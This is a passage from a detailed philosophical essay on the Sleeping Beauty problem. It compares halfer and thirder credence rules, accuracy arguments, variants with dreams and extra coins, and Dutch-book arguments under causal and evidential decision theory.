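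Neal's method troubles the halfer most because it differs so little from the Halfer Rule. Both keep every world that contains at least one position fitting the evidence, and both ignore how many such positions there are. A world is a complete way things could be, so it includes details like the fly and the heart rate. A halfer who uses only two worlds, one for each way the coin can land, leaves those details out. Beauty had perfect recall in the two-world model, so Halpern's theorem protected her. Once her wakings differ in any detail, she loses that protection because she can't remember on Tuesday what Monday's waking was like.

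We can see the consequences by adding random bits to Conitzer's experiment as well. Suppose that, besides the coin, Beauty reads n random bits at each waking, and let p again be 2^−n. When she sees heads and a particular sequence of bits, HH has two chances to produce this evidence, and HT and TH have one each. The Halfer Rule then gives her a credence in a match of (2 − p) ÷ (4 − p). The same rule, applied with the same bits to both experiments, gives these results:

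| Random bits read at this waking | Elga's experiment: credence in Heads | Conitzer's experiment: credence that the coins match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 2/5 | 3/7 |
| 2 | 4/11 | 7/15 |
| 3 | 8/23 | 15/31 |
| Very many | Close to 1/3 | Close to 1/2 |

With no detail, the Halfer Rule gives the halfer's answer to Elga's puzzle but the wrong answer to Conitzer's. Adding enough detail corrects the answer to Conitzer's puzzle, but it also makes the rule effectively the same as the thirder rule. No number of bits gives 1/2 in both columns, so a halfer who wants that result needs a principled reason to ignore the fly on the wall without also ignoring how the coin in front of Beauty came to be the one she sees.

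## Other ways to defend the answer one half

A halfer who gives up the Halfer Rule can answer 1/2 in both experiments, however many bits Beauty reads. Conitzer describes a rule that gives this result. Beauty treats her present waking as if it were picked at random from the wakings she has in the actual world. She learns that the waking picked looks like this one, and she conditionalizes on that in the ordinary way.

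### Picking a waking at random

In the two-coin experiment, Beauty wakes twice in every world. If both coins landed heads, a waking picked at random is certain to show her heads. If only one did, the chance is 1/2. Each world starts with a credence of 1/4, so when she sees heads:

credence in HH = (1 × 1/4) ÷ (1 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 1/2

Since she has ruled out TT, this is also her credence that the coins match. It is the same as on Sunday and doesn't change when the researchers tell her the day, so the foreseeable fall and rise no longer occur. In Elga's experiment, her credence in Heads is still 1/2 when she wakes. Random bits don't change either result, because a single waking picked at random is as likely to begin with a given sequence in one world as in another. But the rule amounts to Lewis's, so her credence in Heads must still rise to 2/3 if she learns that it is Monday.

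Conitzer then changes the two-coin experiment so that Beauty sleeps through any day whose coin landed tails, and therefore sees heads whenever she wakes. Waking rules out TT. HT and TH deserve equal credence by symmetry, and the only reason to give HH more is that she wakes twice in it, which is a thirder's reason. Conitzer concludes that any reasonable halfer must give each of the three remaining worlds 1/3. The random-selection rule gives the same result, because in all three worlds a waking picked at random is certain to show heads.

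The rules give these credences that both coins landed heads:

| | Halfer Rule | Random selection | Thirder rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, after seeing heads | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Original experiment, after also learning the day | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Asleep on tails days, after seeing heads | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Asleep on tails days, after also learning the day | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

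When Beauty is looking at heads, the two experiments differ only in what the researchers do on tails days, and she can see that today isn't one. Under random selection, her credence about the other coin therefore depends on wakings she knows she isn't in. Halfers, unlike thirders, must either accept this or give the same answer in both experiments. If they give the same answer in both and agree that it is 1/3 when Beauty sleeps through tails days, they are back with the Halfer Rule's answer to the original experiment.

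It can be right to let one's conclusion depend on what one might have seen instead, as in the Monty Hall problem. But the last row of the table is hard to accept. Suppose Beauty knows that it is Monday and has seen that the first coin landed heads. The second coin is fair and independent of the first, yet under random selection her credence that it landed heads is 1/3, because every waking in HT is on Monday but only half of those in HH are.

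The rule's answer also depends on which wakings are included in the draw. The calculations above include only those on Monday and Tuesday, but Beauty also wakes on Wednesday, when the experiment is over. If we include that waking in Elga's experiment, one of her two wakings after Heads fits her evidence, and two of her three after Tails. Her credence in Heads is then (1/2 × 1/2) ÷ (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3), or 3/7. If we include every morning of a normal life, her credence is almost exactly 1/3. A halfer can restrict the draw to wakings during the experiment, but she needs a reason to do so.

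Rules of this kind can also make two people disagree when they have the same information. In 2015 John Pittard described a case in which the participants can share everything they know, and used a similar selection procedure to argue that their credences should still differ. The same thing can happen with Beauty and Neal's Prince, who sleeps in her room and whom the researchers wake on both days. Suppose they are awake together, and each imagines a random pick from his or her own wakings. The Prince finds Beauty awake at both of his wakings after Tails but at only one of them after Heads, so his credence in Heads is (1/2 × 1/2) ÷ (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1), or 1/3. Beauty finds the Prince awake every time she wakes, so hers is 1/2. Under the Halfer Rule they would both say 1/2, since neither can rule out a world.

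Pittard accepts the disagreement and thinks there may be "robustly perspectival" contexts, in which two people ought to reach different beliefs from the same evidence. Conitzer replies that a third person could easily make money from Beauty and the Prince by paying the Prince £2.50 for a ticket that pays £6 if the coin landed Heads, then selling it to Beauty for £2.80. The Prince thinks the ticket is worth £2 and Beauty thinks it is worth £3, so both would gladly trade. Conitzer contrasts this with a dispute discussed by Caspar Hare, in which each of two people takes herself to be "the one with present experiences". Nobody could settle a bet on that from a neutral standpoint, so it may make sense for each to be right from her own point of view. This is much less plausible for a coin that Beauty and the Prince can both go and look at.

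### Schwarz's argument from accuracy

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, defends Lewis's answers without a random pick. He asks which credence Beauty, on Sunday, should hope to have after waking if she cares only about its accuracy.

An accuracy measure scores credences by how close they are to the truth. Schwarz uses strictly proper measures, under which anyone with coherent credences expects their own credences to score best. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that someone who wants to maximize expected accuracy should plan to conditionalize. For claims whose truth changes over time, Schwarz scores the new credence against the facts after the update. The professor should therefore plan to be certain at noon that it is noon, even though she is now certain that it isn't. The resulting rule, shifted conditionalization, sets her new credence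 in A equal to her old credence that A would be true after the update, given that her new evidence would be true then.

This rule gives an odd result for the change from Sunday to Monday. Beauty knows on Sunday that she will next wake on Monday, so she should wake with credence 1/2 in Heads and certainty that it is Monday. But if the coin lands Tails, the researchers will put her back in the same state on Tuesday, so she will have the same credences then and will wrongly be certain that it is Monday. Schwarz calls this doxastic fission and proposes that when one update will produce the same credence at several times, the credence's accuracy at each time should count equally.

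In Schwarz's version of the story, the researchers erase Beauty's memory only after Tails. He argues that the mere possibility of a reset affects what she should believe, even if the reset never happens. If she needed to allow for a second waking only when there was going to be one, what she ought to believe would depend on how the coin lands. But if the norms could depend on the toss, then after Heads she ought to be certain of Heads, since that would be the most accurate credence, and she could satisfy such a norm only by luck.

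It remains to weigh one waking after Heads against two after Tails. Squared error is a simple proper measure to try. Let x be Beauty's credence in Heads on waking. Her penalty at each waking is (1 − x)² if the coin landed Heads and x² if it landed Tails. If we *average* the penalties within each world, the expected penalty is:

1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/2 × x²

This is smallest when x is 1/2. If we *add* them up instead, the penalty after Tails counts twice:

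1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/2 × 2x²

This is smallest when x is 1/3. The choice between averaging and adding therefore decides between the halfer and the thirder.

Schwarz argues for averaging with a case in which no one risks losing any memories. Fred lives on a planet called Sunday, which has two moons, Monday and Tuesday. Tonight a machine will scan and destroy his body and rebuild it on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, it will also build a second copy on Tuesday. If we add the copies' accuracy scores, Fred should wake with credence 2/3 in tails, although he has learned nothing unexpected. By the same reasoning, someone undecided between a version of quantum mechanics in which people constantly split and one in which they don't should grow ever more confident in the splitting version without any evidence for it. Schwarz also objects that if accuracy scores are positive, adding makes it better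 to split into many people with very inaccurate beliefs than to remain one person with accurate ones, and if the scores are negative, the preference is reversed.

These are good reasons to hesitate about adding. But one of Schwarz's objections to Fred's new credence is that it violates Reflection, since Fred's credence on Sunday would differ from the one he knows his successors will have. Schwarz assumes Reflection here, so his argument can't independently show that halving is right because it respects Reflection. A thirder who agrees with Elga that Beauty's case is a counterexample to the principle can treat Fred's case as another counterexample.

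Averaging gives the Lewisian halfer a partial reply to the worry about the foreseen rise to 2/3. Suppose the researchers tell Beauty the day at every waking. Her credence in Heads will then be 2/3 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday. If the coin lands Heads, she wakes once, with credence 2/3. If it lands Tails, she wakes twice, with an average credence of 1/3. Her expected credence on Sunday, averaged in this way, is 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3, which is 1/2. For the thirder, the same calculation gives 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4, or 3/8. In this sense, Lewis's answers keep her expected credence at 1/2, though she still knows on Sunday that she will have credence 2/3 when she knows that it is Monday.

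Schwarz concedes that Beauty's *evidence* when she wakes supports Heads to degree 1/3. Much like Milano, he gets this figure by counting Heads and Tuesday as a possibility that being awake rules out. If rationality only required people to proportion their beliefs to their present evidence, Schwarz says, thirders would be right. But he thinks it also requires them to revise their earlier beliefs as well as they can, and that someone who may lose information needs special norms for doing this. These norms are non-ideal because they allow for a limitation. Schwarz writes on his blog that halfing is the most plausible answer if there are genuine norms on how beliefs should change over time, and that thirding follows if there aren't.

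This explains why halfers tend to start from Sunday and thirders from the waking. It also makes the halfer's position less comfortable, since Beauty may know on waking that her evidence supports Heads only to degree 1/3 and still have to believe it to degree 1/2 because she did on Sunday. She hasn't forgotten any evidence from Sunday that would justify the higher figure.

### A dream before waking

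In January 2026, Ackermans published an argument that aims to refute the Lewisian halfer from the halfer's own principles. It adds a detail to Elga's story. Early on Monday, and again early on Tuesday, Beauty has a lucid dream, in which she knows that she is dreaming and can reason as well as ever. The researchers erase her memory on Monday night however the coin lands, so she can't tell the dreams apart. They still wake her later on Monday in any case, and later on Tuesday only after Tails. The argument has three premises:

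1. In the dream, her credence in Heads is 1/2. This follows from Lewis's own argument for 1/2, because she has even less new evidence in the dream than on waking. She has the dream however the coin lands.
2. In the dream, she thinks that it may be Tuesday and the coin may have landed Heads. Some of her credence in Heads therefore belongs to Tuesday, and her credence in H1 is less than 1/2.
3. When the researchers wake her, she conditionalizes on the fact that they wake her today. This rules out Heads and Tuesday and nothing else.

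If x is her credence in H1 while she dreams, then on waking:

credence in Heads = x ÷ (x + 1/2)

This is less than 1/2 whenever x is less than 1/2, so if the premises are true, the Lewisian answer is wrong. If we also assume that each day is equally likely in the dream and that the day is independent of the coin, then x is 1/4 and her credence in Heads falls to 1/4 ÷ 3/4, or 1/3.

A halfer might object to the third premise because self-locating claims don't always allow conditionalization. Ackermans (2024) explains why "the researchers wake me today" does allow it in *Sleeping Beauty*, an earlier version of the argument. "It is noon" changes from false to true while the professor waits, but "the researchers wake me today" has the same truth-value all day. Beauty is unsure of it in the dream and certain of it afterwards, and conditionalization is meant for this sort of change. Lewisian halfers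 can't easily disagree, because they conditionalize on "it is Monday".

Another objection is that Beauty can learn that the researchers have woken her but never that they haven't, so her possible evidence isn't a partition. Ackermans replies with another case. You have no idea which day of June it is. Someone tosses a coin and will kill you in five seconds if it lands heads, unless today is 1 June. Five seconds later you are alive. Conditionalization makes your credence in heads 1/31, which seems about right. The update that would keep Beauty's credence in Heads at 1/2 would instead move all your credence in heads to "heads and it is 1 June", giving that a credence of 1/2. The comparison is effective because you couldn't have observed your death, just as Beauty can't observe that she hasn't been woken.

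The dream doesn't remove the conflict with Reflection, because Beauty still knows on Sunday that her credence in Heads will be 1/3 when she wakes on Monday. But her credence now falls after the dream. During the dream it is still 1/2, and she thinks there is only a 3/4 chance that the researchers will wake her later that day. If they do, she learns something that might have been false.

Ackermans answers the objection that the original Beauty doesn't dream by pointing out that nothing in the original story prevents her from dreaming. Moreover, a memory of having dreamt is no evidence about the coin, since she would have had the dream however the coin landed. Someone who thinks that the same evidence always permits the same credences must therefore give the same answer with and without dreams.

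Schwarz doesn't think that, so he could say the route to a credence matters. Ackermans argues that Schwarz's standard then gives two answers to one question. If Beauty maximizes average accuracy from Sunday to the dream, she gives the four combinations of coin and day 1/4 each. Suppose she then does the same from the dream to the waking. No fission occurs in this step, and one combination has no waking to follow it, so she ends up with 1/3 in Heads. If she ignores the dream and goes straight from Sunday to the waking, she gets 1/2. Schwarz could require her to always start from her most recent credences, but then she should be a thirder if she dreams and a halfer if she sleeps soundly. Even a dreamless Beauty could work out what she would have believed after a dream, and might wonder why she shouldn't believe it now.

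Schwarz has a better reply available, based on a difference between the two versions of the story. Ackermans's researchers erase Beauty's memory after Heads as well as after Tails. Schwarz's do it only after Tails, and he remarks that his argument would still work if Beauty were awake on Tuesday after Heads, provided nobody had reset her memory. In his version, a dreamer on Tuesday after Heads would remember Monday's waking. A dreamer with no such memory could therefore rule out that it was Tuesday after Heads, so the second premise would be false, and being woken would give her no evidence about the coin. This blocks the argument for Schwarz's own version. But it also makes Beauty's credence on Monday, if she dreams, depend on whether the researchers would have drugged her that night after Heads. In the dreamless story nobody thought this mattered, because after Heads she sleeps through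 Tuesday.

### Today's coin

Double halfers escape Ackermans's dream argument because its third premise requires conditionalizing on self-locating evidence, which they don't do. In 2012 Titelbaum devised a different case to test their view. After Beauty's Monday waking, the researchers toss the coin that decides whether to wake her on Tuesday. On Tuesday they toss another fair coin, whether or not she is awake, and its result affects nothing. Titelbaum asks how confident Beauty should be, when she wakes, that *today's* coin will land heads.

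A halfer who thinks Monday and Tuesday equally likely after Tails gets this result:

| Situation | Halfer's credence | Thirder's credence | Credence that today's coin lands heads, in that situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: Monday, and Monday's coin lands heads | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| T1: Monday, and Monday's coin lands tails | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| T2: Tuesday, after Monday's coin landed tails | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
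| Overall credence that today's coin lands heads | 5/8 | 1/2 | |

The exact figure depends on how she divides her credence between the days, but it is above 1/2 unless she is certain that it isn't Tuesday. Titelbaum imagines the researchers handing Beauty the coin to toss herself. She knows that it is fair and that the result can't affect her present condition, yet on the halfer's view she should think heads more likely than tails.

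The Lewisian halfer also gets 5/8, but already accepts that Beauty may depart from the known chance of a future toss. Double halfers are supposed to deny that she may. According to Titelbaum, their main motive is the conviction that a strange schedule of waking and sleeping can't justify any credence other than 1/2 in the outcome of a fair toss.

The case also produces a foreseeable shift for the double halfer. Suppose the researchers are about to tell Beauty the day. Her credence that today's coin will land heads is 5/8, and she knows it will become 1/2 whether they say Monday or Tuesday, though she is awake and loses no memories. The Lewisian's credence becomes 2/3 if it is Monday and 1/2 if it is Tuesday. Weighted by her credences in the two days, 3/4 and 1/4, these average 5/8, her current credence.

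Joel Pust replied in 2023 that thirders are no better off. He agreed that halfers must go above 1/2, but argued that there are two ways to infer Beauty's credence from known chances. The obvious one is that today's toss is a toss of a fair coin, so she should give heads 1/2. The other starts from the experiment as a whole and considers only tosses on days when Beauty is awake:

- There is a single such toss and it lands heads. This has chance 1/2, and today's toss must be the one.
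- There are two such tosses, first tails and then heads. This has chance 1/4, and today's toss may be the one that lands heads.
- No such toss lands heads. This has chance 1/4.

If Beauty adopts these chances as her credences, her credence that today's coin lands heads is more than 1/2. The two inferences look equally good, so the thirder, who relies on the obvious one, also has to explain away the other.

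Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, explains it away. One may infer a credence from a chance only if one has no other evidence that bears on the outcome. Pust's list begins with a case that occurs exactly when Monday's coin lands heads, so giving it credence 1/2 assumes the halfer's answer. Beauty also has other evidence that bears on Monday's coin. She knows that the researchers have woken her today, and therefore that either Monday's coin landed tails or today is Monday. Learning that at least one of two things is true raises one's credence in each, unless one was already certain of that. With the credences from the dream, for instance, it raises her credence in tails from 1/2 to 2/3. She has no comparable evidence about today's coin.

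Pust could object that no rational person could learn such a thing by conditionalizing, because in his view she can't have a belief about "today" beforehand to update. Ackermans thinks she can, but argues that it doesn't matter either way. On this argument, we can show that evidence is relevant by comparing the credences of someone who has it with those of someone who lacks it, and they needn't be the same person at two times.

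This doesn't answer every halfer, because some, apparently including Pust, base their position on the continuity of Beauty's beliefs since Sunday rather than on chances. For them, 5/8 is strange but not self-contradictory. The result does weaken the simple thought that credence in a fair coin landing heads should be 1/2, which attracts most people to halving.

### Who breaks the Sure-Thing Principle?

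In *Too clever by halving*, Button, Rothschild and Spectre (2024) argue against halfers of every kind. Their argument uses a version of Savage's Sure-Thing Principle about learning the answer to a yes-or-no question.

One variant uses two tosses of a fair coin. If the first lands tails, the researchers wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, as usual. If it lands heads, they wake her only once, on Monday if the second toss lands heads and on Tuesday if it lands tails. A halfer should still assign probability 1/2 to heads on the first toss, since the day of the single waking can hardly matter.

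Now suppose the researchers tell her that it is Monday. She can rule out the world in which the first toss landed heads and the second tails, because there she would be asleep. On Sunday she gave that world credence 1/4, the other heads world 1/4 and tails 1/2, so her credence that the first toss landed heads should now be 1/4 ÷ 3/4, or 1/3. By the same reasoning, her credence should be 1/3 if they tell her that it is Tuesday. Since it should be 1/3 whichever day they tell her it is, by the Sure-Thing Principle it should be 1/3 before they tell her.

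Halpern brings the same charge against thirders, whose credence in Heads is certain to fall overnight in Elga's story. Both charges have some merit, but they rest on different comparisons. Halpern compares Beauty's credences before and after a night's sleep, which leaves her unsure what time it is. Button and colleagues compare her credence at one moment with the credences she would have if she learned the answer to a question. They distinguish their principle from Reflection, which they reject, and point out that the two conflict here, since Reflection requires 1/2 on waking and their principle requires 1/3. If we have to give up one of the comparisons, it seems better to give up the one across the night, because the thirder can say that Beauty has lost track of time since Sunday. The halfer can't offer a similar explanation when Beauty is awake, is about to hear what day it is, and knows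 what she will think when she does.

The argument is less general than Button and colleagues claim, however. It defeats the Halfer Rule, under which Beauty does move to 1/3 on learning the day. A Lewisian halfer can reject that step:

| Credence that the first toss landed heads | On waking | If told it is Monday | If told it is Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfer Rule | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Lewis's rule | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
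| Thirder rule | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

On waking, the Lewisian gives credence 1/4 to each of four situations: Monday or Tuesday after tails, and the single waking on Monday or Tuesday after heads. Learning that it is Monday rules out the two Tuesday situations, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2 and she obeys the Sure-Thing Principle. But she still has to defend 1/2 itself, because she now knows that she is awake on Monday, which was certain after tails but had only an even chance after heads. Anyone else who looked in on Monday and found her awake would lower their credence in heads to 1/3, which was also her own credence in heads on Sunday, conditional on her being awake on Monday.

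Button and colleagues have another argument that is also meant to work against this halfer. They change the variant so that Beauty wakes on both days however the tosses land. On the day she would have slept through, the researchers wake her and immediately tell her that the first toss landed heads. On an ordinary waking they tell her nothing. Imagine 40,000 numbered coins, each tossed twice under this scheme, and a screen that lists every coin whose result she would be told that day. The screen lists about 10,000 coins. Of the other 30,000 or so, about 20,000 landed tails on their first toss and 10,000 landed heads. Suppose someone picked one coin at random on Sunday. If it isn't on the screen, her credence that its first toss landed heads should be about 1/3. The other coins are independent of this one, so removing them shouldn't change the answer.

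Few halfers would dispute 1/3 for the screen. The weak point is the step from letting Beauty sleep to waking her and telling her the result. The random-selection rule gives 1/2 if she sleeps and 1/3 if the researchers tell her, just as it treats Conitzer's two experiments differently. Schwarz likewise grants that his accuracy standard doesn't support halving once she is awake on both days. Button and colleagues reply that the cases differ only in how we describe them. In every version Beauty will learn the result on Wednesday, when the experiment is over. If the researchers tell her on Tuesday instead, we can say that they woke her during the experiment or ended it a day early. Button and colleagues make a similar point about starting the experiment a day late.

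This reply works well against anyone who draws at random from the wakings "in the experiment", because that draw needs the same boundary to exclude Wednesday. It works less well against Schwarz, because for him the question is whether a memory reset will make the same update apply again, and that doesn't depend on where anyone says the experiment ends.

The Halfer Rule does worst. It gives 1/2 when there is one coin, because Beauty can't rule out any world, and about 1/3 when there are 40,000. When there are two coins and the first coin's number isn't on the screen, her credence that the first coin landed heads is 3/7 if the second coin's number is missing too and 1/3 if it is showing. Button and colleagues find it absurd that two equally irrelevant facts about another coin should matter to different degrees. Both figures are below 1/2, so a Beauty who has checked only for the first coin's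 number knows that her credence will fall when she looks for the second.

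## Whether foreseeable shifts can be exploited by bets

Someone who knows that her credence in a claim is about to fall looks easy to exploit. A bookmaker can sell her a bet on the claim today and buy it back tomorrow for less. If she is bound to lose, the bookmaker has made a Dutch book against her, which many philosophers take as a sign that something is wrong with her credences. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, halfers and thirders have each produced Dutch books against the other side. Whether these books succeed depends partly on what the bookmaker knows and partly on how Beauty values an act that she may also perform on another day.

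### What a Dutch book over time shows

David Lewis devised a Dutch book against anyone who plans to update by some rule other than conditionalization, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. We can see how it works by adapting an example from Milano. Betty's credence that a fair die will show a three, given that it shows an odd number, is 1/3. But she plans to raise her credence in a three to 1/2 if she hears that the number is odd. A bookmaker offers her these trades (the currency doesn't matter, so all stakes in what follows are in pounds):

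- Before the roll, she sells him a ticket for £2 that pays £6 if the die shows a three. They cancel the sale if the number is even.
- Also before the roll, she bets 50p at even odds that the number will be odd.
- If she hears that the number is odd, she buys the ticket back for £3.

She considers each trade fair when she makes it. If the number is even, she loses 50p on the second trade. If it is odd, she wins 50p but pays £3 for a ticket she sold for £2, so she again loses 50p overall. If she had planned to conditionalize, she would have paid only £2 for the ticket, and the scheme would have failed.

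A person can be open to a sure loss even when their present credences are sensible. The man who is about to take LSQ would sell a ticket today for a penny that pays £1 if he can fly, and he will buy it back tomorrow for 99p. He loses only because he rightly expects to go wrong later. For this reason Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, treats the Dutch book for Reflection as a sign of self-doubt, not incoherence.

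A sure loss also proves nothing if the bookmaker is cheating. Suppose your credence in rain tomorrow is 1/2. You would pay £5 for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains, or £5 for one that pays £10 if it stays dry. A bookmaker who already knows the weather can offer you only the losing ticket. You are certain to lose, but you would refuse to trade if you knew how he chose his offers. Briggs therefore requires that the agent be willing to accept the bets even when she knows exactly how the bookmaker will behave. Keeping the bookmaker ignorant isn't enough, because, as Conitzer (2015) points out in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, the scheme would be just as unfair if somebody else stopped an ignorant bookmaker from calling on the wrong day.

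The most obvious Dutch book against thirders breaks this rule. On Sunday, Beauty pays £15 for a ticket that pays £30 on Heads. On Monday, when her credence in Tails has risen to 2/3, she pays £20 for a ticket that pays £30 on Tails. She has spent £35 and will get back £30. Christopher Hitchcock explained in 2004 why this test is unfair. If the bookmaker calls only on Monday and Beauty knows it, she can infer the day from his arrival. Her credence in Tails then returns to 1/2, and she won't pay more than £15 for the second ticket. If he calls at every waking, she buys the second ticket twice after Tails and ends up £5 ahead. The thirder can foresee that her credence in Heads will fall to 1/3, but an honest bookmaker can't exploit the change in this way, because he can't single out Monday any more than she can.

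Hitchcock stops the bookmaker from using information Beauty lacks by putting him to sleep as well. The bookmaker sleeps and wakes when she does and takes the same drug, so he knows only what she knows. He then has to make her the same offer every time they wake.

### Four books

Hitchcock used this sleeping bookmaker against halfers:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday: £15 for a ticket that pays £30 on Tails | −£15 | +£15 |
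| Monday: £10 for a ticket that pays £20 on Heads | +£10 | −£10 |
| Tuesday, if she is awake: the same ticket again | No bet | −£10 |
| Total | −£5 | −£5 |

Every price is fair to someone whose credence in Heads is 1/2, and the bookmaker can lower each one by a few pence so that she prefers to buy. A thirder would refuse the Heads ticket, which is worth only £6.67 to her. The book works against Lewisian and double halfers alike, since both assign Heads a credence of 1/2 on waking.

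The double halfer's credence in Heads never moves in Elga's experiment, so she obeys Reflection, and the Dutch book against her doesn't exploit a foreseeable shift. She still loses £5 because she makes one more bet after Tails than after Heads. Milano uses this fact to reconcile the book with Lewis and Teller's result, which concerns bets at two times, one before the evidence arrives and one after. Milano concludes that conditionalizing is necessary for avoiding Dutch books over time, but isn't sufficient when the number of bets can vary.

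Halpern replies that nothing in the story settles how often a bet should pay. Suppose the researchers ask Beauty at each waking how the coin landed. If they give her £1 for every correct answer, she expects to win £1 by always saying tails and only 50p by always saying heads, even if she thinks the two equally likely. If they pay once per experiment, neither answer is better. Halpern uses the second arrangement to construct a book against thirders:

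| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday: £15 for a ticket that pays £30 on Heads | +£15 | −£15 |
| Every waking: £20 for a ticket that pays £30 on Tails, settled once per experiment | −£20 | +£10 |
| Total | −£5 | −£5 |

If Beauty buys the Tails ticket at both wakings, she pays for it once and collects once. The price is two thirds of the payout, which matches her credence in Tails, and the bookmaker needs no secret knowledge. (Briggs attributes the flawed Monday-only book to Halpern, but the 2018 text of Halpern's paper uses this unusual settlement rule for the second ticket.) It is less clear that a thirder should think the ticket worth £20, because if the coin landed Tails and she also buys a ticket on the other day, today's ticket adds nothing.

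Halpern also considers a bookmaker who calls at only one waking, whichever way the coin lands. Thirders and double halfers would then agree about the odds. An offer is certain in H1, but after Tails it comes in only one of T1 and T2, so a thirder who knows the arrangement and receives an offer has credence 1/2 in Heads, the same as a double halfer. A Lewisian halfer who reasons this way raises her credence from 1/2 to 2/3, just as she does when she learns that it is Monday. Halpern concludes that the right betting game is obvious for someone with a clock and much less so for Beauty.

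In 2008 Kai Draper and Joel Pust avoided the difficulty by having someone tell Beauty that it is Monday before she makes the second bet. Conitzer describes their Dutch book without stakes, so the amounts here are illustrative. On Sunday, a Lewisian halfer pays £15 for a ticket that pays £30 on Tails. On Monday she learns the day, her credence in Heads rises to 2/3, and she pays £20 for a ticket that pays £30 on Heads. The tickets cost her £35 in total and exactly one of them will pay £30, so she loses £5 however the coin lands.

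Beauty is offered one bet at each of two times, and she knows what time it is on both occasions. The bookmaker can exploit her even if she hears the whole plan on Sunday. Her expected credence is 1/2 if she averages over the wakings in each world, but this doesn't protect her, because the bookmaker trades only on Monday. Thirders and double halfers are safe because both have credence 1/2 in Heads after learning that it is Monday, so neither will pay more than £15 for the second ticket.

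Double halfers who follow the Halfer Rule face a similar book in Conitzer's two-coin experiment. The stakes here are illustrative and not Conitzer's. Beauty wakes and sees one of the coins, and her credence that the coins differ rises to 2/3. She pays £4 for a ticket that pays £6 if they differ. The researchers then tell her the day, her credence that the coins match returns to 1/2, and she pays £3 for a ticket that pays £6 if they match. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she has spent £7 to receive £6.

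She loses this amount on Monday and again on Tuesday, however the coins landed. The bookmaker could have been asleep beside her and needs to see only what she sees. She is awake throughout and remembers the first purchase when she makes the second. The profit in this book comes from the change of mind itself, unlike the profit in Hitchcock's.

### When one choice is evidence of another

So far Beauty has valued a ticket by multiplying its payout by her credence that it will pay. Whether she should depends on her decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an act's value depends on what it brings about, while under evidential decision theory it depends on what one should expect given that one does it. The two theories usually agree, but they can disagree when a choice is evidence of something the chooser can't influence. Beauty's choices on waking are like this. If the coin landed Tails,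 she is in the same state of mind on both days, so her decision now is excellent evidence of her decision on the other day.

Frank Arntzenius noticed in 2002 that this matters for bets like Hitchcock's. Suppose a halfer wakes and considers paying £10 for the ticket that pays £20 on Heads. If she is a causal decision theorist, she treats the other day's bet as fixed. Buying now gains her £10 after Heads and costs her £10 after Tails, so the ticket is fair, and a few pence off the price will persuade her. If she is an evidential decision theorist, she reasons that if she buys now, she buys at both wakings after Tails:

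1/2 × £10 − 1/2 × £20 = −£5

She refuses, so the Dutch book fails. Her credence in Heads is still 1/2, but the most she would pay for the ticket is £6.67, the same as a thirder.

An evidential thirder has the opposite problem, because she counts the second waking once in her credence and again in her expected winnings. Briggs constructs a book against her. On Sunday she makes a bet that wins £15 on Heads and loses £15 on Tails. At every waking the bookmaker offers her a bet that loses £20 on Heads and wins £5 on Tails. She expects to win the £5 twice after Tails, so the second bet looks fair:

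1/3 × (−£20) + 2/3 × £10 = 0

She loses £5 overall whichever way the coin lands. This is in effect Halpern's book, except that the £10 he pays once after Tails is split between the two wakings. A causal thirder values the same bet at 1/3 × (−£20) + 2/3 × £5, or −£3.33, and declines it. She also has good reason to be wary of Halpern's own version, because if she expects to buy at her other waking, buying now gains her nothing after Tails and costs her £20 after Heads.

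Briggs also proves that the other two combinations are safe, given certain assumptions:

| | Halfer Rule | Thirder rule |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | Loses to Hitchcock's book | No Dutch book |
| Evidential decision theory | No Dutch book | Loses to Briggs's book |

The two safe agents disagree about the coin but accept the same bets. Let P be the credence that an agent would give a world if she ignored how many positions it contains, and let N be the number of positions in it that fit her evidence. Each agent accepts a bet when the sum of P × N × payoff over all the worlds is positive. The causal thirder weights her credence in each world by N, while the evidential halfer multiplies the payoff by N because she expects to repeat the bet N times.

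To show that nobody can make a Dutch book against such an agent, Briggs compares her with an imaginary person who bets only once in each world and uses P alone as her credence. Lewis and Teller's work shows that nobody can make a Dutch book against this person if she conditionalizes. For every bet that the real agent accepts, Briggs describes one that the imaginary person would accept, with each payoff multiplied by the expected number of bets. A Dutch book against the real agent would therefore yield one against the imaginary person, which is impossible. The proof assumes that the agent always chooses the same way when she can't tell two positions apart, that accepting a bet gives her no evidence about the coin, and that a bet has no effects besides its payoff.

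Briggs finds the same pairing of decision theories with credences when the aim is accuracy instead of money. As with Schwarz's squared-error penalties, adding up Beauty's inaccuracy over her wakings favours 1/3, and averaging it within each world favours 1/2. Briggs thinks causal decision theorists should add, counting each waking in full, because Beauty's accuracy on Monday does not cause her accuracy on Tuesday. If they averaged, they would reward credences that are too low in worlds with many wakings. Briggs thinks evidential decision theorists should average, because an accurate credence at one waking is conclusive evidence of the same accuracy at all the others. If they added, they would reward credences that are too high in such worlds.

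This argument is weaker than the one about bets, because a bookmaker's profit doesn't depend on a standard for the right credence. Calling a credence too high or too low does require such a standard, and halfers and thirders disagree about what it is.

The argument makes Beauty's opinion about a coin depend on her theory of how to act, which may seem odd. Briggs admits that it mixes practical with epistemic rationality, but replies that the usual arguments for credences obeying the probability rules do too. Briggs also gives a reason to prefer one of the safe combinations. Evidential decision theorists need the Halfer Rule, which is sensitive to irrelevant details like Van Horn's random bits. This sensitivity is a point, perhaps a weak one, in favour of causal decision theory.

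### How far the evidence reaches

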